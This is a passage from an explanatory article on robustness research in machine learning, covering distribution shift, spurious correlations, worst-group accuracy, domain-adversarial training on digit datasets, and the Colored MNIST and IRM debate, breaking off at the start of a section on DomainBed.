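# How a few small benchmarks came to define robustness research, and what they miss

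## Distribution shift, spurious correlations and how robustness is scored

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep working when the data it is used on differ from its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift. A classifier that reads chest X-rays well at one hospital may do worse at another, and a program that identifies animals in pictures from one set of wildlife cameras may fail on pictures from a camera elsewhere. Researchers have proposed training methods to reduce such failures for well over a decade.

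Much of the field has settled on a few small image datasets for comparing the methods: handwritten digits, birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water (Waterbirds) and photographs of celebrities (CelebA). They take little compute, and researchers know in advance which misleading pattern each contains. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who introduced *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets from practical applications, call synthetic datasets like these image sets "important testbeds for systematic studies" but warn that these do not generally reflect the shifts that arise in real use.

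### Training, validation and test data

Researchers training a classifier normally split the available examples at random into three parts. They use the training data to set the model's parameters and the validation data to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide when to stop training. They hold back the test data until the end, then use the model's score on them to estimate how it will do on new examples. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) explain in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that this estimate depends on the test data resembling the data the model will be used on elsewhere, but a random split only guarantees that they resemble the training data.

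Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its AUC was 0.931 on unseen X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

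The higher AUC, 0.931, owed a good deal to the network's ability to tell two hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test data. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. When they scored the pneumonia network on each site separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did about as well on Indiana's X-rays as on those from the other two sites.

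To test that explanation, the team assembled artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When one institution had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the score on pooled test data rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The evidence is limited. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 has an interval from 0.745 to 0.885, and performance fell clearly at the outside hospital in only three of five comparisons. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) examines the same problem in models that learn from X-rays and clinical text together, where the text can also carry signals peculiar to its source.

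### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

Nothing in ordinary training works against this. The standard procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average error over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input such as an image, $y_i$ is its correct label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, and the formula has no term for why a prediction was right. If the hospital helps predict pneumonia in the training data, using the hospital as a cue lowers the average loss.

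A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a model can do well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls decision rules of this kind shortcuts. They perform well on test data like the training data but fail on data that differ systematically.

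In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance once the shapes moved. Test scores on the original layout could not have shown whether a network had learned shape or position. The training pictures fit both rules, so they could not show which one was intended either. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore partly a judgment about what the network is for, and a person has to make that judgment because it can't be derived from the data.

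### Domains, groups and two kinds of accuracy

Researchers annotate the data by domain or by group. A domain is one source or condition of data, such as one hospital, one camera, or sketches as opposed to photographs. A group is finer and contains all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds, for example, has two kinds of bird on two kinds of background, which makes four groups, including waterbirds on land. Group labels are annotations that identify which group each example belongs to.

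With groups in hand, there are two natural ways to score a classifier. Write $a_g$ for its accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ for that group's share of the data. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\, a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g .$$

Small groups have little effect on average accuracy. The Waterbirds training set contains 4,795 images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. A model that got all 56 wrong and every other image right would still average 98.8%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, reported that a network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test data but 60.0% on the worst group. The same network had classified every training image correctly, so the gap did not show in its training accuracy.

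(The average hides a convention. Waterbirds has a test set with a more even mix of backgrounds than its training set, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* data. The habit has lasted; *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) computes average accuracy the same way.)

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the same groups, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies and cannot fall below the lowest of them. The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the labeled groups and assumes that the examples within each group stay the same in kind, so it does not cover, for example, a waterbird on a parking lot.

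Accuracy on the group of waterbirds on land measures how many of those birds the model recognizes, but not how often it mislabels other birds as waterbirds. Precision, the share of the model's "waterbird" labels that are correct, reflects those errors. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared a large number of trained models and found that those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst. A medical screening tool with this trade-off would catch more of the overlooked patients but also alarm more healthy ones. Whether that trade is a good one depends on the use, but a ranking by worst-group accuracy alone ignores the lost precision.

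### Three problems under one word

"Robustness" covers at least three different tasks in this literature, and a method built for one may have nothing to offer for another.

In *domain adaptation*, developers know where the model will be used. A laboratory that is about to install its classifier at a particular hospital may already have X-rays from that hospital, but without diagnoses to use as labels. It can still use the images to see how the new data differ and adjust the model.

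In *domain generalization*, the model is trained without any data from the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a setup in which the researcher has labelled data from several training domains and must assume that something they have in common also holds in the test domain. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives an example from pathology, where the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, and incidental differences in how the hospitals stain their slides may mislead the model. The usual score is average accuracy in the test domain.

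In *subpopulation shift*, every kind of test example already occurs in the training data, though some are rare, and the proportions change between training and testing. A robust model stays accurate on the rare groups, and the usual score is worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds and CelebA are benchmarks for this setting.

Real cases can mix the tasks. One dataset in *WILDS* consists of satellite images, and to do well on its test a model must be accurate both in years after the training period (unseen domains) and in every region of the world (rare groups). But success at one kind of shift is poor evidence of success at another. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand blurred or noisy images but still lose accuracy when the images come from a different dataset. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

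Resistance to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to fool a model, often by changes too small to see, is a different problem again.

### Model selection

Papers often discuss model selection only briefly. In this step, researchers choose a model's settings and when to stop training based on its score on held-out validation data. In ordinary machine learning, the choice is easy because the validation data resemble the test data. Under distribution shift they may not, so the researcher has to decide what the validation data should look like, which amounts to guessing what the shift will be.

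Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways to select a method's settings for domain generalization. Researchers can tune on examples held back from each training domain, which assumes that the new domain will be similar. They can also leave out one training domain at a time and keep the settings that do best on the omitted domains, which assumes that the test domain comes from the same distribution of domains. The third option is to tune on data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an "oracle" and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, since it uses information that is supposed to be unavailable. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to select its settings, and they consider a method without such a rule incomplete.

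Rare groups raise the same difficulty, because almost all the leading methods rely on validation data with group labels, even those that don't use them in training. To measure what happens without those labels, Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules on six datasets with an ideal rule that always stops at the highest worst-group accuracy. Compared with the ideal rule, stopping at the best average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15 points. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class was highest, which requires class labels but no group labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points. Across all twelve datasets in the study, with no group labels in training or validation, the best training method beat ERM by about 6 points, so a careless stopping rule can easily have a larger effect than the choice of method.

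*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which tuning by plain validation accuracy produced models with almost perfect accuracy on the common groups and almost 0% on the worst group. The validation data contained the same spurious correlation as the training data, so the tuning favoured models that used it.

### What a score is evidence of

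A benchmark is a dataset together with the metric used to rank methods or models on it. Waterbirds scored by worst-group accuracy is therefore a different benchmark from Waterbirds scored by average accuracy, and a different method may rank first on each. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds the requirement that a community of researchers adopt the combination as its shared way of comparing methods.

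Interpreting the ranking is harder. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that people take it to measure. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a school exam. Alice has spent weeks studying Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob memorized the chapter the night before. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, and Bob gets the better grade. The grade is a good measure of how much of the chapter a pupil can recite, and it misleads only when a teacher takes it as a measure of how well the pupil understands history.

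Construct validity is an idea from psychology, where many of the things worth measuring cannot be observed directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats it as a matter of degree that researchers must argue for with several kinds of evidence. AI researchers often skip that argument. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

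Convergent validity is agreement between tests of the same property. If two thermometers disagree, for example, at least one of them is off. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, apply this idea to robustness and expect two valid benchmarks of similar difficulty to rank methods in a similar order. But agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it seems, because two tests can share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of models that score the risk of reoffending. Models that all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will tend to agree, and all of them will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two datasets made by pasting objects onto backgrounds could likewise agree because they share a flaw.

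Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds directly measures how well a model labels the hardest of four kinds of composite picture. It supports the broader claim that a method "makes models robust to spurious correlations" only with added assumptions about how other data resemble these pictures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) asks researchers to write such assumptions down, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow their claims to fit.

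The cases below cover two questions about each dataset: which features of a model and which choices by the researcher raise the score, and whether a method that does best on the dataset also helps on data that nobody built as a benchmark.

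## Handwritten digits: transfer tests and Colored MNIST

MNIST contains small grayscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Since the 1990s researchers have tried new methods on it first, because a small network can learn it in minutes. On its own, though, MNIST has almost no distribution shift. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues note in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that the digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and that the dataset's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

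So anyone who wants a shift has to create one. Some researchers train a model on one collection of digits and test it on another. Arjovsky and colleagues instead made Colored MNIST by adding a misleading pattern to MNIST, in which a digit's color predicts its label during training and the opposite label at test.

### Training on one set of digits, testing on another

Transfer tests usually pair MNIST with USPS or SVHN (Street View House Numbers). USPS has 7,291 training and 2,007 test images of digits from US mail. SVHN has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images cropped from photographs of house numbers, often with cluttered backgrounds.

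Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, added MNIST-M. They took a random patch from a color photograph and inverted its pixels wherever an MNIST digit has ink. For each pixel and color channel,

$$I^{\text{out}} = |I^{\text{digit}} - I^{\text{photo}}|.$$

The result is only slightly harder for people to read than plain MNIST, but a network trained on MNIST does much worse on it because the strokes and background no longer have constant colors.

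In the standard test of domain adaptation, a model trains on labeled images from one collection (the source domain) and unlabeled images from another (the target domain), and is scored by its accuracy on the target. Digit collections suited this test because they all share the same ten classes, which lets one classifier work on all of them, and because they are large enough to train a deep network from scratch. The main alternative at the time was Office, a set of object photographs whose largest domain had 2,817 labeled images, so Ganin and Lempitsky had to start from a pretrained network when they used it.

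### Domain-adversarial training

Before a network picks a label, it computes a list of numbers, called features, from the image. Ganin and Lempitsky reasoned that if the features of source and target images are indistinguishable, a rule that predicts labels from the source features should also work on the target features.

Their network has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier. Each training step goes as follows:

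1. The program draws 128 images, half of them labeled source images and half unlabeled target images.
2. The feature extractor computes features for all 128.
3. The label predictor predicts the digit for the source images. The domain classifier predicts, for every image, which domain it came from.
4. Both classifiers adjust their own parameters to reduce their own errors.
5. The feature extractor adjusts its parameters to reduce the label predictor's error and to *increase* the domain classifier's error.

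The last step is the unusual one. If $L_y$ is the label loss, $L_d$ the domain loss and $\mu$ the step size, the feature extractor's parameters $\theta_f$ change by

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

With a plus sign before $\lambda$, this would be ordinary training on two tasks, and the features would come to separate the domains. Ganin and Lempitsky implemented the minus sign in standard software by placing a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. They raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 because the gradient from an untrained domain classifier is mostly noise. After training, only the feature extractor and label predictor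 are used.

They compared the method with a network trained on source images alone, with an older technique called subspace alignment, and with a network trained on the target's own labels, which serves as a ceiling. They also included a pair of traffic-sign datasets with 43 classes. All figures are accuracy in percent on the target:

| Source → target | No adaptation | Subspace alignment | Gradient reversal | Ceiling | Share of gap closed by gradient reversal |
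|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.5 | 60.8 | 81.5 | 98.9 | 58% |
| Computer-drawn digits → SVHN | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 66% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 59.2 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 99.5 | 29% |
| Computer-drawn signs → real signs | 74.0 | 76.4 | 88.7 | 99.9 | 57% |

These are large gains, and the comparison was generous to subspace alignment because Ganin and Lempitsky chose its main setting by its accuracy on the target test data. From MNIST to SVHN, however, their own method did not improve on the unadapted network, and they knew of no other unsupervised method that did. They attributed this to SVHN being more varied than MNIST. A network trained on SVHN already produces features in which the two domains mix, while a network trained on MNIST produces features that keep them well apart.

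The method became known as DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gave a longer account of it. Other researchers reused parts of the method. For instance, *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) used the gradient reversal layer to merge three training steps into one.

By 2021, MNIST → MNIST-M had little room left for improvement. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) reran methods from 20 papers on it. Nine methods or combinations of methods scored between 93.0% and 95.9%, against a ceiling near 99%. Plain DANN was one of the nine, at 93.8%.

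DANN had scored 81.5% in 2014, so about 12 of the 14 points between that score and the best one in 2021 came from rerunning DANN itself. This split is rough because the two set-ups use different networks and average accuracy differently. Musgrave and colleagues also tried 100 settings for each method and kept whichever did best on the target's labels, and gains from that kind of tuning are hard to distinguish from gains from a better algorithm.

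### What the digit pairs leave out

The two domains in every digit pair share the same ten classes, and only the appearance of the digits changes. MNIST and MNIST-M also have the same label frequencies, because both use the same handwritten digits. Real domains often have different label frequencies, as the two hospitals in the X-ray study did.

Matching features across domains can fail badly in that situation, even when training succeeds completely. Suppose the task is to tell 3s from 8s. The source has 500 of each, and the target has 1,000 images, of which 900 are 3s. After training, the classifier makes no errors on the source, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. The classifier labels half of the source images "3", so it must also label half of the target images "3". But 900 of the target images are 3s, so the matching causes at least 400 of them to be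 mislabeled.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the error rates on source and target. If the features match perfectly, then

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, D_{\text{JS}}(\text{source labels}, \text{target labels}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the 3s and 8s this guarantees an error of only about 7%, much less than the 40% that direct counting gives. Zhao and colleagues say themselves that their bound is not always tight. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) draws the blunt conclusion that methods of this type are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions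 differ.

Equal label frequencies don't guarantee success either. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those *below* 1½ belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 if the number is between −½ and 1½" classifies every input correctly in both domains. But if the domains are matched by sliding both onto the interval from 0 to 1, class 1 becomes the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. A rule that is perfect on the source is then wrong on every target input.

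An older theorem explains the failure. It bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, a distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest combined error that any single rule could achieve on both domains, plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. DANN's training reduces the first two terms. Nobody can measure the third without target labels, and in the example above it rose from 0 to 1 as the domains moved closer together.

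Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on four transfers among the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose label frequencies differ somewhat. Target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the fall to the mismatch in label frequencies. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since the digits also differ in appearance, but the pattern fits the theory. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) varied the frequencies on purpose, using pairs of digits from MNIST and USPS and removing some examples of one digit from MNIST. DANN's accuracy dropped sharply. The paper's explanation is that DANN's features placed one digit from the source close to the *other* digit from the target.

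### Rerunning the adaptation methods

If accuracy peaks early and then declines, a researcher needs to know when to stop, but in domain adaptation there are supposedly no target labels to guide that decision. To see how researchers had handled this, Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 domain adaptation papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which came with official code. In 30 of the 35, the code selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels, and in two more by accuracy on a subset. Six papers claimed to use one of three published selection methods that need no target labels, but the code for five of them used the target labels anyway.

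They then tested selecting models without target labels. One rule selects models whose predictions are confident and spread evenly over the classes. On MNIST → MNIST-M it chose a model with 54.1% accuracy, when the best available model had 95.2%. The unadapted network scores about 58%, so skipping adaptation would have worked slightly better than following this rule. A second rule reached 67.0% after the team discarded models that did poorly on the source, and a third selected a model at 10.0%, which is chance for ten digits. On most of the tasks they tried, the loss from choosing without target labels was larger than the gap between the best method and DANN.

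The gap between new methods and DANN also shrank when Musgrave and colleagues tuned all methods with equal care. On OfficeHome, a benchmark of everyday objects in artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, papers from 2021 reported new methods beating DANN by an average of 20.3 points on the task with the largest difference. In the team's tests, the largest gap was 7.9 points.

For the question of whether digit scores carry over to anything else, the most useful result is the disagreement between datasets. Office31 is a version of the Office photographs mentioned above. STAR samples its classifier at random during training, and MCC penalizes predictions that confuse classes with one another. The figures are accuracy in percent from Musgrave and colleagues:

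| Method | MNIST → MNIST-M | Office31 | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| DANN | 93.8 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| STAR | 95.0 | 79.1 | 56.2 |
| MCC | 63.1 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

A researcher who tested only on digits would have published STAR and dropped MCC, because STAR is among the best methods there and MCC barely helps. On OfficeHome, MCC is the best method, while STAR is the worst and lowers performance overall.

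This is weak convergent validity, though the shift may not be the only reason. The photograph experiments started from a large network pretrained on ImageNet, and the digit experiments from a small one trained on MNIST, so some methods may need good features to start from. Implementation details also matter a great deal. When Musgrave and colleagues attached DANN's domain classifier to the network's final output instead of an earlier layer, accuracy on digits fell from 93.8% to 69.1%, while accuracy on OfficeHome rose from 65.7% to 67.2%. Some of the digit results do carry over to photographs. DANN beats no adaptation on all three benchmarks, and MCC combined with DANN scores well on all of them.

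### How Colored MNIST works

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method for domain generalization, which has to do without target images, and they built Colored MNIST to test it. They started with MNIST and made three domains, two for training and one for testing, as follows:

1. Give each digit from 0 to 4 the label 0, and each digit from 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%.
3. Choose a color that agrees with the flipped label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. Red agrees with label 1 and green with label 0.

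A rule that uses only color is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, for an average of 85%. In the test domain it is right 10% of the time. A rule that uses only shape is right whenever the label was not changed in step 2, which is 75% of the time in all three domains.

A model can't do better in training by combining color and shape than by using color alone. The choice between them matters only when they disagree. Color is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of training images, while the reverse is true in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%, so following color every time is most accurate. ERM fails on this dataset because the designers made color the better cue. Without the 25% label flips, shape would predict the training labels perfectly, and ERM could minimize its training error by learning shape.

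Real data may well contain cases where the true signal is noisy and a spurious one is cleaner. But this is a stronger condition than having a spurious correlation, and success on Colored MNIST is evidence about how a method performs under the stronger condition.

### The IRM objective and its penalty

IRM, or invariant risk minimization, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. (The literature on IRM calls domains "environments".) Let $\Phi$ be the function that computes the features, $w$ the classifier on top of them, and $R^e$ the average loss in domain $e$. The full objective is

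$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

The condition on the right is new. It requires that no other classifier using the same features would have a lower loss in any single domain.

The requirement excludes color. With labels, colors and shapes coded as +1 or −1 and squared loss, the best prediction from color alone is 0.6 times the color in the 80% domain and 0.8 times the color in the 90% domain, so no single multiplier is best in both. The best prediction from shape alone is 0.5 times the shape in both of these domains and in the test domain.

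As written, the problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, because checking the condition means training another classifier to completion for every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty and called the result IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and its output is multiplied by $w$, a single number fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether the loss in domain $e$ would fall if all predictions became slightly more or less confident. If it would not fall in any domain, the penalty is zero. A predictor that relies on color is overconfident in the 80% domain or underconfident in the 90% domain, so its penalty is positive.

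The table puts the two simple rules next to the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues measured over ten runs:

| | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Color-only rule (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Shape-only rule (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

ERM mostly followed color, as expected from the arithmetic. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than any rule can achieve on new images from the training domains, so it must also have fitted some of the random flips. IRM's test accuracy was 50 points higher than ERM's, and a network that never saw the colors scored 6 points higher still.

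Two facts weaken this as evidence for IRM in particular. First, Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching the distribution of features within each class across domains could in principle solve the task equally well, since the digits and label frequencies are the same in every domain, so Colored MNIST can't distinguish between the two principles. Second, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) says that Arjovsky and colleagues set ERM's options arbitrarily but tried random options for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training *and test* domains. The 66.9% therefore shows that some setting of IRM can ignore color, but not that anyone could find that setting without test labels.

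### Where the penalty and the principle come apart

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for color. The shape bit disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every domain, and the color bit disagrees with probability $\beta$, which varies by domain. Colored MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$, with $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.1$ in training and $0.9$ at test. With these values, the linear version of IRM on which the practical penalty is based finds the shape-only predictor, as the full objective does.

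They then set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta$ to 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training domains. Shape is now a better cue than color, which should make the problem easier.

Take predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically. Such a predictor is fixed by two outputs: $a$, when shape and color both indicate +1, and $b$, when shape indicates +1 but color indicates −1. A shape-only predictor has $a = b$. With squared loss, the penalty is zero when

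$$0.74a^2 + 0.26b^2 = 0.70a + 0.10b \qquad (\beta = 0.2),$$
$$0.70a^2 + 0.30b^2 = 0.65a + 0.15b \qquad (\beta = 0.25).$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that either $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$. If $a = b$, the solutions are the predictor that IRM is meant to find, with both outputs at 0.8, and a useless one that always outputs 0. If $a + b = 1.25$, there are two more solutions, one of which is $a \approx 0.956$, $b \approx 0.294$. This predictor depends heavily on color but still has a penalty of exactly zero. It also has a lower training loss than the shape-only predictor, so the linear version of IRM favors it.

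The flaw comes from replacing the full condition with a single scale factor. The full objective requires that *no* change to the classifier would help in any domain. Here one would, because the best output for a given combination of shape and color differs between the domains. But the penalty only tests whether multiplying all outputs by the same number would help, and the errors in $a$ and $b$ cancel out in that test. Adding training domains doesn't fix this. The coefficients in the equations change linearly with $\beta$, so the equation for a third domain is a weighted combination of the first two and rules out no further solutions.

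In a test domain where the color correlation reverses ($\beta = 0.9$), the expected loss is 0.18 for the shape-only predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the linear version of IRM. Linear IRM therefore relied on color more than ERM did. But all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and are 90% accurate in every domain, because $b$ is positive in each of them and the sign of the output always follows the shape. IRM's failure is in the confidence of its predictions, so a benchmark scored by accuracy, as Colored MNIST is, would give all three the same score.

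The result was milder with real networks and real digits. Kamath and colleagues ran each method 100 times with random settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 clearly had lower test loss than ERM, but selecting a run using only the training domains would have yielded a model notably worse than one that always outputs 0. On the modified version, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally well. IRMv1's disadvantage became more visible in a network that processes color and shape separately, a setup closer to the two-bit problem.

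Kamath and colleagues also found problems that the penalty does not cause. In one family of domains they constructed, two different features each support a perfectly invariant predictor. One predictor has the same loss in every domain, while the other's loss varies. If the varying loss happens to be low in the training domains, even the full IRM objective picks that predictor, which then does worse in other domains. Sampling noise also causes trouble because, with finite data, the measured correlation between shape and label will differ slightly between domains, and then there may be no useful predictor that satisfies the invariance condition exactly. When they shifted the two-bit probabilities by half a percentage point or less, the linear version of IRM fell back to always outputting 0.

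### More spurious features than domains

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that IRM's success depends on how these two numbers compare. In the paper's model, each input is a mix of normally distributed features. Some are invariant, meaning their relation to the label is fixed, and $d_e$ are spurious, meaning their relation to the label changes from domain to domain. If the mixing is linear and there is unlimited data from $E$ training domains, IRM finds the right predictor when $E > d_e$. When $E \le d_e$, the solution with the lowest loss uses spurious features.

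Suppose, for example, that there are two training domains and two equally noisy spurious features. In one domain the first feature is twice as strongly tied to the label as the second, and in the other domain the second is twice as strongly tied as the first. Neither feature is stable, but their sum is equally informative in both domains. The same classifier on the sum is therefore best in both, so it passes IRM's test, but it fails in a new domain where both correlations reverse. Each additional domain removes one such combination, so the number of domains has to exceed the number of spurious features.

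Photographs presumably have far more spurious features, such as lighting, background, camera, framing and season, than a benchmark has domains. By this count, Colored MNIST is in the favorable regime, unlike most applications. The count is only a guide, since the theorem assumes normally distributed features and the color in Colored MNIST is binary.

For nonlinear mixing, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves like the ideal invariant one on almost all the training data but like ERM on nearly all inputs from sufficiently different domains. Its penalty is exponentially small in the number of spurious features, so the practical objective hardly distinguishes it from the invariant predictor. If the spurious correlations reverse, its accuracy can be close to zero. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but leaves open whether training would find it. Kamath and colleagues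 add that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the predictor can in effect memorize the region each one occupies. In Colored MNIST the domains overlap completely, since every digit appears in both colors in every domain.

### What IRM's defenders can still claim

In the two-bit counterexample, the full IRM principle still selects the shape-only predictor, at $\alpha = 0.1$ as well as at $\alpha = 0.25$, so the failure comes from the linear shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues had already written that a linear classifier might let non-invariant predictors through. They left the question for future work and said that they had no guarantee for the nonlinear case.

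Searching for invariance is provably the right approach under some conditions. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove that an invariant predictor achieves the best possible worst-case performance across all allowed domains, even in nonlinear problems, if every domain has a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label. They give the example of a dog photographed on grass. A photographer could recreate the same light and wind in a studio with a blank background, and then only the dog would carry information about the label. Colored MNIST meets the condition if the allowed domains include one where color is assigned at random. But whether the condition holds depends on which domains are allowed. If all the animals in the data and in future use appear in their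 natural habitats, the background is always informative, and discarding it lowers accuracy.

The penalty may be repairable too. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the fact that IRMv1 never compares the domains with each other. It checks each domain against a quantity that itself changes from domain to domain. Their alternative requires the average product of prediction and label to be equal across domains. In the two-bit problem this means

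$$0.70a + 0.10b = 0.65a + 0.15b,$$

which holds only if $a = b$, so the color-dependent solutions disappear. They report near-optimal results on image problems where IRMv1 did poorly. Their guarantee for linear problems still needs more training domains than spurious features, though, and their analysis assumes that label frequencies are the same in every domain, the assumption that already caused trouble for feature matching.

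This exchange also supports the use of small benchmarks. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and known probabilities, so Kamath and colleagues could reduce it to two equations and find exactly where the penalty fails. They could not have learned this from a drop of a few points on hospital data.

Arjovsky and colleagues did not claim that IRM should beat ordinary training (ERM) everywhere. Their paper closes with a dialogue between two fictional students, who observe that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label tends to be the same in every domain. ERM then "has great chances of succeeding". The students expect more from invariance when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray. Most image benchmarks are labeled by people looking at the images, and when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later reran the methods under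 one protocol, ERM did as well as the best of them.

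## DomainBed and WILDS: rerunning the methods under one protocol

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalization, but the results were hard to compare because the papers used different networks and datasets, and some did not explain how they had chosen their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote a common test program, DomainBed, and used it to rerun nine methods under the same conditions.

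### Seven datasets and 45,900 networks

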